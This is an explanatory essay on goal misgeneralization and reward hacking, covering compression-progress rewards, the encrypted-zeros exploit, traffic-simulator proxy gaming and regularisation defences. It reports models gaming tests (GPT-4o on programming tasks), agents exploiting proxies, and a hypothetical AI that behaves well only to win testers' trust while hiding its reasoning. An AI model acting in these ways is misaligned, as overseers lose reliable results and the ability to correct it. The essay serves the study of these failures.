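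These agents generalised by shape more than by colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained to fetch a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. The bias evidently depends on the details of the set-up, so it is hard to predict. Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when the second did not reward them. Developers also train language models in several stages, but results from small mazes may not carry over.

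*Goal Misgeneralization* gives an early example with a language model. The researchers showed Gopher, a DeepMind model, ten worked examples that each required requesting the values of two unknowns before calculating an answer. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it responded with a question about the value of 6.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) created this ambiguity on purpose in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained two copies of a model on different documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other explained them by pro-American values. They then trained both copies on identical examples of those preferences. The examples fitted both values, but each copy learned the one in its earlier documents and came to favour it more widely.

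It is unclear how long such an influence lasts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a related technique with documents about misaligned AI. The effects tended to disappear after further training in reasoning and did not extend to more realistic tests.

Training on correct outcomes can also teach a model the wrong behaviour. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal describes prompting a model to game the tests on programming tasks, then discarding every answer that did so. After training on the remaining answers without that prompt, GPT-4o gamed tests more often than before, while GPT-4.1, which started at a high rate, did so less often. The remaining answers included the model's reasoning, and in about a third of them the model stated an intention to pass the tests, so training may have reinforced that reasoning along with the correct code.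 Unlike the coin agent, GPT-4o showed the problem on tasks of the same kind as those in training.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this kind of failure with the finding that training a model on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice, can make it misbehave much more broadly. That case is less similar because the training examples were often bad to begin with.

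### Training predictors to disagree

If the training data fit several goals, a designer can try to find those goals before choosing one. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a method for doing this with classifiers. Their illustration is a set of labelled photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that looks only at the background gets all of them right. The method works as follows:

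1. Train a network with two or more *heads*, which share most of the network but give separate answers. Each head has to label the cows and camels correctly.
2. At the same time, show the heads unlabelled photographs from the conditions in which the classifier will work, including cows on sand and camels on grass. Push the heads to give statistically independent answers to these.
3. Find the unlabelled photographs on which the heads disagree most, and ask a person to label a few.
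4. Keep the head that agrees best with the person.

The second step calls for independence because disagreement alone is too easy to achieve. A head that always gave the opposite of another head's answer would disagree on every new photograph while using the same feature. The method therefore penalises *mutual information*, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. Suppose the new photographs contain equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and background. Two heads that always give opposite answers share one bit of information, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer. A head that uses the animal and one that uses the background share none, because they agree on half of the photographs. One label for a cow on sand then shows which head to keep.

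Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where every waterbird in the labelled set had water behind it and every landbird had land. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a classifier handled worst. Training the heads to differ raised this accuracy to 82.4 per cent, from 34.8 per cent for an ordinary pair of separately trained classifiers. Asking a person to choose between the two ordinary classifiers raised it only to 36.0 per cent, because both had learned much the same thing.

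Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to CoinRun, using a proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward, and the algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at one typical image for each and chose the coin reward. A more cautious version involved no human choice and pursued the average of the two rewards, much as inverse reward design considers several interpretations of a written reward.

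| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Only moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Pursues the candidate that a person picked | 71.70% |

A single answer from a person made a large difference. The paper's title says the problem is solved, but the best agent still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

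All of this requires unlabelled examples of the new kind. The researchers in the tank story could have discovered their mistake with unlabelled photographs that included tanks in sunshine. More photographs from the same two days would not have helped, because a tank detector and a weather detector would have given identical answers on them, leaving no disagreements to ask a person about.

This requirement is especially hard to meet when an optimiser will use the classifier, because the search produces the new cases, and nobody can collect examples of a design or plan that no one has thought of yet. A designer can run the optimiser, ask a person about the results on which the heads disagree, retrain and repeat. That is practical for pictures or game levels, where a bad result does little harm, but not for an action that does irreversible harm the first time. The heads may also agree on a new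 case and all be wrong, since a few heads can represent only a few of the possible categories. Adding more heads and deferring to a person whenever any head rejects a case would catch more of these errors, but *Goal Misgeneralization* warns that a system which needs unanimous agreement may be too cautious.

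## Compression progress as the goal of an AI

When a machine learns its goal from examples, the examples may fit several goals. A formula avoids this ambiguity because it gives a definite score to every case, including cases nobody has seen. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, proposed a formula that rewards an AI for finding better ways to compress its observations.

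To compress data is to find a shorter description from which a computer can reconstruct the data exactly. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber describes scientific discovery as compression. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write, and anyone who knows it can record the fall of many apples in far less space than a list of their positions would need. Einstein's general relativity shortened the record further by explaining observations that deviated from Newton's predictions.

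Schmidhuber's agent stores everything it observes and does. A program called the compressor keeps looking for shorter descriptions of this history, while another part of the agent learns which actions lead to the most reward. In its simplest form, the reward for an improvement to the compressor is

reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

where C is the number of bits a compressor needs to describe the history. Both compressors have to describe the same history, so the agent earns nothing merely because its latest observations happen to be simple.

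An agent with this reward gains nothing by sitting in a dark room, where it can already predict everything, or by watching white noise on a screen, which it can never compress. It earns the most reward from patterns it has not yet found but can learn. Schmidhuber argued that science, art, music and jokes are all by-products of this drive in people. He presented the idea at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009. According to a live report in The New Atlantis (2009), he gave caricature as an example, saying that one artist could represent Barack Obama's face in five lines.

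Schmidhuber's claims for the idea varied in strength. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), he postulated that intelligent agents "function or should function" in this way. In the 2008 paper, he added the compression reward to the agent's rewards for tasks, mainly to encourage exploration when task rewards are rare. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* attributes a much stronger claim to the 2009 talk, that gains in compression are the best and most moral goal for an AI. The live report of the talk doesn't mention this claim, which is the one Yudkowsky attacked.

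### A million encrypted zeros

During questions after the talk, Yudkowsky suggested a better way to earn the reward. The AI could build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros, shows the AI the encrypted stream and then reveals the key. Steve Rayhawk raised much the same objection in 2009, and Moshe Looks of Google published it as *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010).

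Suppose the device starts with a million zeros and a random 256-bit key. A common type of cipher expands the key into a million random-looking bits and flips each bit of the message wherever the matching bit is a 1. Since this message is all zeros, the result is the random-looking bits themselves. The compressor finds no pattern in them and has to store all million.

Then the device reveals the key, and the compressor can replace the whole stream with an instruction to encrypt a million zeros with that key. If the compressor already has a program for the cipher, this instruction takes about 300 bits: 256 for the key, 20 for the number of zeros and a few more for the rest. The agent saves about 999,700 bits.

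No other activity could do much better. An agent can't save more bits than it receives, and the device lets it save over 99.9 per cent of them. An agent that knows its surroundings well saves much less on ordinary observations, because it can already compress most of them as they arrive, and some of the rest is noise that it can never compress.

Whether the agent can repeat the trick depends on its compressor. The history used in the test includes the new key. An old compressor that had learned to find keys and apply them to earlier data would shrink the new stream as well as the new compressor, so the agent would earn nothing in the second round. For the agent to earn more, the device would have to vary its method, for example by changing the cipher. But much of Schmidhuber's earlier work used predictors, which predict each observation from the ones before it. Because the key comes after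 the stream, the old predictor still fails on the stream, while the new one has stored the key and succeeds. An agent with this kind of compressor earns almost a million bits for every new key.

The compressor must also be able to run a cipher. Schmidhuber noted that a simple statistical learner can't predict the digits of π, although a very short program can compute them. An agent limited to such a learner would gain nothing from being given a key.

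### Why an unlimited compressor gains nothing

The encrypted stream always had a short description, which a compressor with unlimited time could find by trying every possible key until one reproduced the start of the stream. It could then describe all million bits in a few hundred bits before the device revealed the key. Revealing the key would save no more bits, and Looks accepts that the objection disappears for such an agent. But trying all 2^256 possible keys at ten trillion a second would take about 10^64 seconds, far longer than the universe's age of about 4 × 10^17 seconds.

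In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for pseudorandom generators, which expand a short random seed into a long output that no efficient program can reliably tell from true randomness. For an output of *n* bits, an efficient observer without the seed faces at least *n* − 2 − *nε* bits of apparent randomness, where *ε* is the observer's negligible advantage in telling the two apart. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, though much of cryptography assumes it. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) gives the example of gzip, a common compression program that almost never shrinks truly random data. If gzip often shrank the generator's output, it would be a quick test for telling the two apart, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out.

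Schmidhuber's paper also gives a version of C that adds the logarithm of a program's running time, so that doubling the time adds one bit. Under this measure, the running time of a program that searches all 2^256 keys adds only about 256 bits, and learning the key reduces the total by a few hundred bits instead of a million. In Looks's version, where the stream is exponentially longer than the key, the reduction is smaller still. But this assumes that the agent has the search program and gets credit for it without ever being able to finish running it. Schmidhuber's reward depends on what the agent's actual compressor achieves, and he proposed it specifically for agents with limited computing power.

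### Defences of the proposal

The encryption device is a weaker objection to the 2008 paper than to the claim about morality, because the paper also lets the agent earn rewards for other tasks. But the paper's example of combining the two rewards is adding them. If a task is worth 1,000 points and each round with the device is worth almost a million, the agent will neglect the task. Giving compression a small enough weight would prevent this, but then the tasks would determine the agent's purpose, and compression would only help it explore.

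The agent observes a real device, compresses what it observes and receives exactly the reward that the formula prescribes. It does not tamper with its reward signal, so protecting the signal would make no difference. Some defenders have nevertheless described the device as a case of wireheading, in which an agent interferes with its own reward signal. If they were right, the device would not count against this goal in particular, because almost any goal is vulnerable to wireheading.

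Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Position*, develop the idea further without discussing encryption. They define interestingness by the compression progress an agent can expect in future. Under two of the three mathematical assumptions they examine about how data arise, recent progress on an object is a sign of more to come, and the expectation fades as further effort produces no progress. They also warn that artificial data may yield some progress at first and then no more. This is true of any single encrypted stream once the agent has the key, but the device can always produce another stream. An agent that had made progress with a thousand keys would have good reason to expect more from the next one.

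### Three formulas for an unforeseen maximum

Arbital uses *unforeseen maximum* for cases in which a designer picks a criterion because its best option looks good, but the machine finds a higher-scoring option that the designer never considered. Let *U* be the criterion and *V* the designer's own standard of value. *N* is the set of options the designer considered, *M* is the set the machine can find and carry out, and E[*U* | π] is the expected score of option π. The problem arises when:

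1. π₁ = argmax E[*U* | π] over all π in *N*. The best option that the designer considered is π₁, in this case doing science and art.
2. π₀ = argmax E[*U* | π] over all π in *M*. The best option that the machine can reach is π₀, the encryption device.
3. E[*V* | π₀] ≪ E[*V* | π₁]. By the designer's own standard, the machine's choice is much worse.

If *M* contains everything in *N*, the machine's choice must score at least as high on *U* as the designer's favourite. But the third formula does not follow from the other two. A strong chess program also finds moves that its programmers never considered, and these are usually better, because checkmate defines success exactly.

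Arbital therefore adds a premise about *V*: human values are so complex that hoping to capture them in a short formula is like hoping to find a 1,000-byte program that prints *Hamlet*. Another premise is the *orthogonality thesis*, that a highly intelligent agent can pursue almost any goal. Muehlhauser made much the same point to Hibbard.

The encryption example requires a weaker assumption than this, namely that encrypted zeros lack most of what people value in science and art, which hardly anyone would dispute. Complexity also doesn't guarantee a bad result, because a formula that leaves out many values can still lead to a good outcome if the options that score highest happen to serve those values too. The general argument therefore requires some reason to expect that the highest-scoring options won't serve the omitted values.

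### Why the highest scores go to extreme options

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* gives such a reason, based on an observation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An optimiser that maximises some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. For instance, maximising the number of smiley faces makes each face as small as possible.

The same thing happens to the contents of the encrypted stream. Encryption makes any message look random, so an agent without the key needs a million bits to store a million-bit message. Once the agent has the key, it saves more bits the less information the message contains. Suppose ordinary text compresses to a fifth of its length.

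| Encrypted message | Bits before the key | Bits after the key | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Ordinary text | 1,000,000 | about 200,000 | about 800,000 |
| Zeros | 1,000,000 | about 300 | about 999,700 |

The agent earns the most reward by encrypting a message that contains no facts, because every fact takes up space in the compressed history and reduces the reward. Encrypting an encyclopaedia would leave the agent with something to read afterwards, but it would earn less.

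A criterion with a definite target can also lead to extremes. In Arbital's example, a robot scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if not. When the cauldron is 99.9 per cent likely to be full, the robot can raise the probability to 99.99 per cent by building helpers to keep refilling it. A robot that maximises its expected score will do so if extra effort carries no penalty. If each helper lowered the score by 0.01, a gain of 0.0009 would not justify building one. Penalties and diminishing returns can give a moderate option the highest score, provided that the designer has included every penalty that matters.

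### Why designers miss such options

In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky attributes the oversight to how people search. Someone looking for ways to compress observations thinks of normal, appealing options and discards ridiculous ones before asking how they would score. The machine has no such filter unless somebody gives it one. Arbital adds that people attached to a noble goal may resist the counterexample even after hearing it.

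This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal, and Schmidhuber's own record fits it only partly. His first curious agents, in 1990, earned rewards for prediction errors. By 1991 he had realised that such an agent would seek out noise, which it can never predict, and he began rewarding improvements in prediction instead. So he did look for unattractive ways to score well and found one, but he missed another that an audience member spotted during the questions. Critics with no stake in a criterion can evidently find some of its bad options quickly, but they may still miss the one that scores highest.

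### When the options grow after testing

Testing the AI before giving it much power may not solve the problem. Suppose testers give a compression-seeking agent a telescope and a library but no means of building or programming anything. Its best option is to study the stars and the books, so it behaves like a scientist. When they later give it a computer, it starts encrypting zeros in pursuit of the same goal.

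Arbital describes such a *context disaster* by setting the value of never running the AI to zero. The option with the highest *U* has a positive *V* during testing, but a negative one after the AI gains new abilities. An unforeseen maximum occurs when the designer fails to imagine an option, whereas a context disaster can happen to a designer who relied on watching the AI behave well, including one whose AI learned its criterion from examples.

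Good test results are misleading here only if the agent can't take the bad option during the tests. Encrypting zeros takes a few lines of code, so testers would probably see the problem as soon as they let the agent write programs. Bad options that require much greater abilities are harder to expose safely.

The philosopher John Danaher objected that rigorous tests in a confined environment should still show whether an AI is safe. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a stranger who promises you a billion dollars tomorrow, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. Asking for five-dollar bills today would not show whether the stranger is honest, because a con man would hand them over too. This reply assumes that the AI behaves well only to win its testers' trust, as a machine that wanted smiles might, and it applies only to evidence from outward behaviour. Yudkowsky allowed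 that a record of the AI's reasoning could help if it captured the first thought of hiding something, before the AI had learned to hide its thoughts.

### Blocking one bad option at a time

Schmidhuber's 1991 change worked as he intended, since noise yields no lasting improvement in prediction. But a stream that looks like noise until a key arrives does yield lasting improvement. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this pattern, in which banning the highest-scoring option leads an optimiser to a similar option just outside the ban. In its main example, the programmers of an AI that maximises happiness penalise it for giving people heroin. The AI switches to cocaine, then to drugs not yet on any list, then to paying humans to administer heroin. After several more bans it behaves well, until it becomes capable enough to alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

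Looks proposed a broader correction, in which the agent would still earn rewards for saving bits, but with weights that reflect how much the data matter, so that books and faces count but pseudorandom streams do not. This would block the encrypted zeros. But a device could encrypt the same photograph of a face repeatedly, with a new key each time. The decoded data would all be faces, and after the first one the compressor would need to store little more than the keys. If repeated faces were excluded, the device could use slightly different ones. To prevent this permanently, the weights would have to express what makes data worth understanding, which the formula was supposed to supply.

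Finzi and colleagues' measure offers another possible solution, though they designed it for choosing training data, not as a goal for AI. They separate the structure that a limited observer can learn from data, measured by the length of the best model of the data, from the part that remains unpredictable. A new key adds only a few hundred bits to the model, so an agent rewarded for learning structure would gain far less from the device. But they also show that computation alone can create learnable structure. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, produces moving objects that an observer can study. An agent with this reward might run such simulations forever, since the measure does not depend on whether the structure is useful.

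A patch can still be enough when the designer can check every option. In noughts and crosses, a rule against playing in the centre leaves no other square that is almost the centre. A patch also works when the goal is exact, as in chess. New loopholes keep appearing only when there are many varied options, the criterion fails to capture what the designer values, and the system keeps searching for whatever scores highest.

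Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that a system built to maximise a simple goal minus a list of exceptions "looks totally doomed". He therefore doubted that sensible developers would build one, and saw the problem as an argument for systems that do not maximise an explicit goal. Yudkowsky thought that advanced systems would end up maximising something over a rich set of options whatever their designers intended, and suspected that this was their real disagreement.

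## Average speed as a measure of traffic flow

The agent that encrypts zeros is hypothetical, but researchers have measured a similar failure in a traffic simulator. The goal there is short journeys, and the proxy is the cars' average speed.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a highway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can and braking when they get too close to the car in front. A neural network controls how hard a few automated cars accelerate or brake, based on the position and speed of each one and of the cars just ahead of and behind it.

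Average speed is a sensible proxy under ordinary driving. Cars move quickly when traffic flows freely and slowly in a jam, so high average speeds go with short journeys. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) checked this in the same simulator. They trained a network to imitate the human driving model and found that higher average speeds correlated with better commute-time scores.

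A network trained to maximise average speed finds another way to raise it by keeping an automated car stopped on the ramp, trapping the cars behind. The cars on the highway then never have to slow down to let anyone in. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp. If the two merge, all 22 travel at 20 metres per second. If they stay on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second, and the average over all 22 cars rises to 22.7, even though the people on the ramp never reach their destinations.

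When a car slows from 20 metres per second to zero, the total of all the cars' speeds falls by only 20 metres per second, and slightly faster traffic elsewhere can make up for that. The stopped car's journey time, however, keeps growing for as long as it stands still.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured the damage. Their true reward is the commute time with a minus sign, so scores closer to zero are better.

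| Network controlling the automated cars | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |
| Imitates human driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed | −57.38 |

The network trained on average speed did about 25 times worse than the one that imitated human drivers. Its score would have been even lower if the simulated runs had lasted longer. The automated cars could have improved traffic considerably, because they did so when controlled by the network trained on the true reward.

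### Sudden drops as networks grow

Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes to maximise average speed. The smaller ones merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, the networks instead stopped the car on the ramp, which sharply raised the proxy reward and sharply lowered the true reward. The smaller networks controlled the same brakes and could have stopped too, but they never learned that stopping raised the proxy reward.

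The researchers tested nine proxies in four simulators, covering traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. Some proxies put the wrong weights on the right factors, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. Some used a different measure, such as average speed instead of commute time. Others measured only part of the system, such as speeds near the merge. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly.

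A larger network does not always do more harm. In the Atari game *Riverraid*, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, so their scores also rose. An agent can also become more capable without a larger network. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.

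A developer could test a series of ever larger networks, see steady improvement, and still get a sudden drop with the next one. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad networks without using the true reward. They took a small network known to behave acceptably and measured how often its choices would have differed from the suspect network's.

The three detectors worked unevenly. A detector should give a bad network a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one, which would happen half the time by chance. For the average-speed proxy, the detectors did so 53, 55 and 71 per cent of the time. Each fell below 60 per cent on at least one of the five tasks.

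### A definition that almost every proxy fails

Average speed seems to be a reasonable proxy that fails when a network optimises it, but this kind of failure is hard to define precisely. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition, which compares *policies*, or rules for choosing an action in each situation. A proxy is *hackable* if some policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

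Their main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an *open set*, meaning that they include some policy and every policy sufficiently similar to it. On any such set, two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable must be equivalent. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same score, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. The set of all policies contains an open set, so a non-trivial proxy is unhackable over all policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

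A small change in the set of policies can make a proxy hackable, as the household robot shows. Suppose its owner, who values all three rooms equally, now rewards it for the bedroom as well as the attic. This proxy is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it, but hackable if the robot can also act at random. For example, a robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.9 and never cleans the other rooms has an expected score of 0.9 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen scores lower on the proxy, at 0, but higher on the true reward, at 1.

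The same thing happens in general because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward is like an even slope across a map of policies. Unless two slopes point in exactly the same direction, some step goes up one and down the other. Every such step is available when the policy's probabilities can change slightly in any way.

It doesn't help to consider only policies with nearly the best proxy score, or only those that almost always take the same action in a given situation, because these sets also contain open sets. But for any finite list of policies in which at least two behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

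Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts disagreements that would never matter in practice. A dishwashing robot might have some policy that scores badly on clean dishes but solves climate change. That policy would make clean dishes a hackable proxy, although no robot would come across it while learning to wash dishes. The theorem also does not imply that an optimiser will find the bad policies. Average speed is hackable by this definition, but so is almost every other proxy, including many that work well.

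### A definition based on ordinary driving

Laidlaw and colleagues start from how designers choose proxies. A designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind, such as human driving, and picks a measure that tracks the goal under that behaviour. They call this behaviour the *base policy*. Their definition has two parts:

1. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy.
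2. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

Average speed passes the first test but fails the second. The first test excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as one that favours longer commutes when the goal is to shorten them. The second sets a threshold for failure, so a mediocre policy doesn't count as reward hacking. The proxy can be very wrong about situations that never arise under the base policy.

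The definition also covers rewards learned from examples. If a learned reward's average squared error is at most 20 per cent of the true reward's variance under the base policy, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8.

The result of the first test depends on the choice of base policy. Pan and colleagues had also compared proxy and true rewards, using complete runs by the networks they were training. Most of their proxies correlated strongly and positively with the true reward, even when training on the proxy did harm. The exception was average speed in the merging simulator, which correlated negatively. Speed tracks commute time when the automated cars drive like people, but it may not when a network drives them differently.

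### How much true improvement a proxy gain guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation to prove a lower bound on how much a new policy improves the true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the new policy's improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The rest of the formula works as follows:

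- χ² (chi-squared) is a measure of how far the new policy departs from ordinary behaviour. For each situation and action, divide how often it occurs under the new policy by how often it occurs under the base policy. Average these ratios over what the new policy does, then subtract 1. A policy that behaves just like the base policy has a χ² of 0. A policy that spends all its time in situations that make up a fifth of ordinary driving, in their usual proportions, has a χ² of 4.
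- 1 − *r*² is the share of the proxy's variation that the true reward does not account for. With a perfect correlation it is 0, and the whole penalty disappears.
- The square root is the most that the new policy can have gained from this unrelated part of the proxy, by seeking out situations where the proxy is too generous. Any further proxy gain must come from the true reward.
- Dividing by *r* converts what is left into true reward, because one standard deviation of true reward is worth only *r* standard deviations of proxy reward.

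Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations. Then 1 − *r*² is 0.36. If χ² is 4, the penalty is √(0.36 × 4) = 1.2, and the true gain is at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1.0 standard deviation. If χ² is 16, the penalty is 2.4, and the bound is (2 − 2.4)/0.8 = −0.5, so the new policy might be better or worse than the base policy.

Despite the factor 1/*r*, a weaker correlation gives a weaker guarantee, because a policy can't raise the proxy by more than √χ² standard deviations. A policy that raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations with a χ² of 4 has reached this limit. The guaranteed true gain is therefore at most half of √χ² when the correlation is 0.8, and about 15 per cent of √χ² when it is 0.3.

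The guarantee is not useful for the network that blocks the ramp, because human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp and stay there, so the network's χ² divergence from the base policy is very large. If the base policy never did this, the divergence is infinite.

### Limiting situations instead of single actions

The bound suggests training an agent safely by rewarding it for the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Copying the base policy brings no gain in the proxy and no penalty, so if the designer sets the penalty as the formula requires, a policy that maximises this penalised reward is never worse than the base policy on the true reward.

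The penalty depends on a policy's *occupancy measure*, which is how often it takes each action in each situation. Nobody can calculate this exactly in a realistic simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a second network to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. The higher the probability this network assigns to a situation coming from the new policy, the more the new policy must be visiting that situation compared with the base policy, and the larger the penalty.

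A simpler and more common method compares single actions. It measures how much the agent's choice of action differs from the base policy's in each situation the agent reaches. Developers of language models usually measure this with KL divergence.

In the traffic simulator, both methods stopped the network from blocking the ramp. The best χ² limit on situations and actions gave a true reward of −1.15 thousand, and the best KL limit on actions gave −1.33 thousand. Both are much better than the −2.28 thousand from human-like driving.

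The difference was much larger in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where a network sets the insulin dose based on the patient's glucose level. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. The base policy imitates a standard controller that the simulator's designers had tuned.

| Insulin policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
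| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |
| Proxy, with a χ² limit on situations and actions | −47.6 |
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy, with a KL limit on actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy, with no limit | −599.0 |

The limit on actions prevented the disaster but did not improve on the base policy. The limit on situations and actions achieved most of the possible improvement.

This is because small changes to single actions can add up. A network that saves money by giving slightly less insulin each time hardly differs from the base policy at any one dose, but over many doses the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A limit on actions compares the network with what the base policy would do for a patient already in this state, whereas a limit on situations penalises the network for letting patients reach it.

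Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness affects almost every limit on actions. For example, an agent in a good situation might have a 1 per cent chance of making an irreversible mistake at each step. A new policy that raises this to 2 per cent chooses the same action almost all the time, but spends only half as long in the good situation on average. If the proxy scores the bad situation higher, the gain can outweigh the penalty for changing the actions. For any such penalty, at any scale, there is a case in which a policy improves the penalised score but does worse than the base policy.

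The choice between χ² and KL mattered less for insulin. A KL limit on situations and actions gave −48.9 thousand, almost as good as the χ² version, and a χ² limit on actions alone gave −74.8 thousand. In theory χ² is safer because it penalises unusual behaviour more heavily. If a situation becomes 1,000 times as common, its χ² penalty grows in proportion to 1,000, but its KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of 1,000, which is about 7.

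### The price of staying close to ordinary behaviour

These guarantees are relative to the base policy, so they are worth little if that policy is bad. A designer who wants to automate a task that nobody yet does well may have no good base policy to start from.

The limit also rules out good behaviour that the base policy never shows. If the best way to merge involves a manoeuvre that no human driver has tried, its χ² is infinite, just as it would be for a harmful new manoeuvre. Quantilizers, which sample from the higher-scoring part of ordinary behaviour, have the same drawback.

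The pandemic simulator gives an idea of how much improvement this can prevent. The agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. The base policy scored −12.26, and the best of the limited policies scored −10.24. An agent trained on the true reward scored −2.65, so the limited policy achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. Some of the shortfall may come from the proxy itself, because an agent trained on it has no reason to reduce political cost.

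The bound may fail to identify a good policy even when that policy stays within ordinary behaviour. For any correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards and never does anything the base policy wouldn't, but the guaranteed gain is never above zero. An agent that strictly followed the bound would then keep the base policy.

The strength of the penalty is hard to set in practice, because the formula for it requires the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which the designer can't observe. The results above use whichever strength gave the best true reward in tests. In traffic, a penalty a quarter as strong as the best one let the network go back to blocking the ramp, with a score of −54.35 thousand. For insulin, a penalty five times as strong as the best one gave −113.3 thousand, which is worse than the base policy. An ideal optimiser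 would not do worse than the base policy under a stronger penalty, so the insulin result presumably reflects the difficulty of training with a strong, estimated penalty.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, criticise this reliance on the true reward and propose an alternative. The designer assumes only that the true reward has some correlation *r* with the proxy under the base policy. For each policy, the method considers all the rewards that fit this assumption and finds the reward under which the policy would do worst. It then looks for the policy whose worst case is best.

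The worst reward has an exact formula. Roughly, it gives low scores to situations that the new policy visits more often than the base policy did, as far as the correlation with the proxy allows. This leads to a tighter lower bound, again in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ *r* × proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

Any policy would need to depart from ordinary behaviour by some amount to raise the proxy that much, and the new bound does not penalise that amount. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 2, the two bounds compare as follows.

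| χ² | Bound from Laidlaw and colleagues | Bound from Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 11.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | −0.5 | −0.48 |

The improvement is large for a policy that raises the proxy as efficiently as possible and small for one that diverges further. Both bounds reach zero at the same point, where χ² equals the squared proxy gain divided by 1 − *r*². The tighter bound therefore guarantees more for policies already shown to be safe, but doesn't extend that guarantee to any others.

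Liu and colleagues also found that, in practice, the earlier method had trained the network that estimates the penalty too little, so some policies still reached situations that the base policy never visited. Training the network more thoroughly greatly reduced this.

In the researchers' tests, the new method had better worst-case scores than the earlier one and remained competitive on the true reward. But the worst-case comparison favours the new method, which maximises that quantity. The worst-case scores also leave out runs that reached situations the base policy never visited, where the worst plausible reward has no lower limit. The designer still has to choose a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that no principled method exists for choosing it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case score, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin.

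A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This rules out rewards that no designer would want, and the worst-case weights show which features a policy neglects. But the version depends on the designer having listed the right features, because it can correct for wrong weights more easily than for a missing feature. The traffic proxy uses speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, while the true reward uses commute time instead of speed. When the researchers tested the policies on rewards built from the true features, this version lost much of its advantage.

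### Repairing the reward with human comparisons

None of these methods changes the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead correct it with human judgements. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record some runs by this policy and some by a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers.
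3. Ask a person which run in each pair is better.
4. Train a network to produce a correction, and add it to the original proxy.

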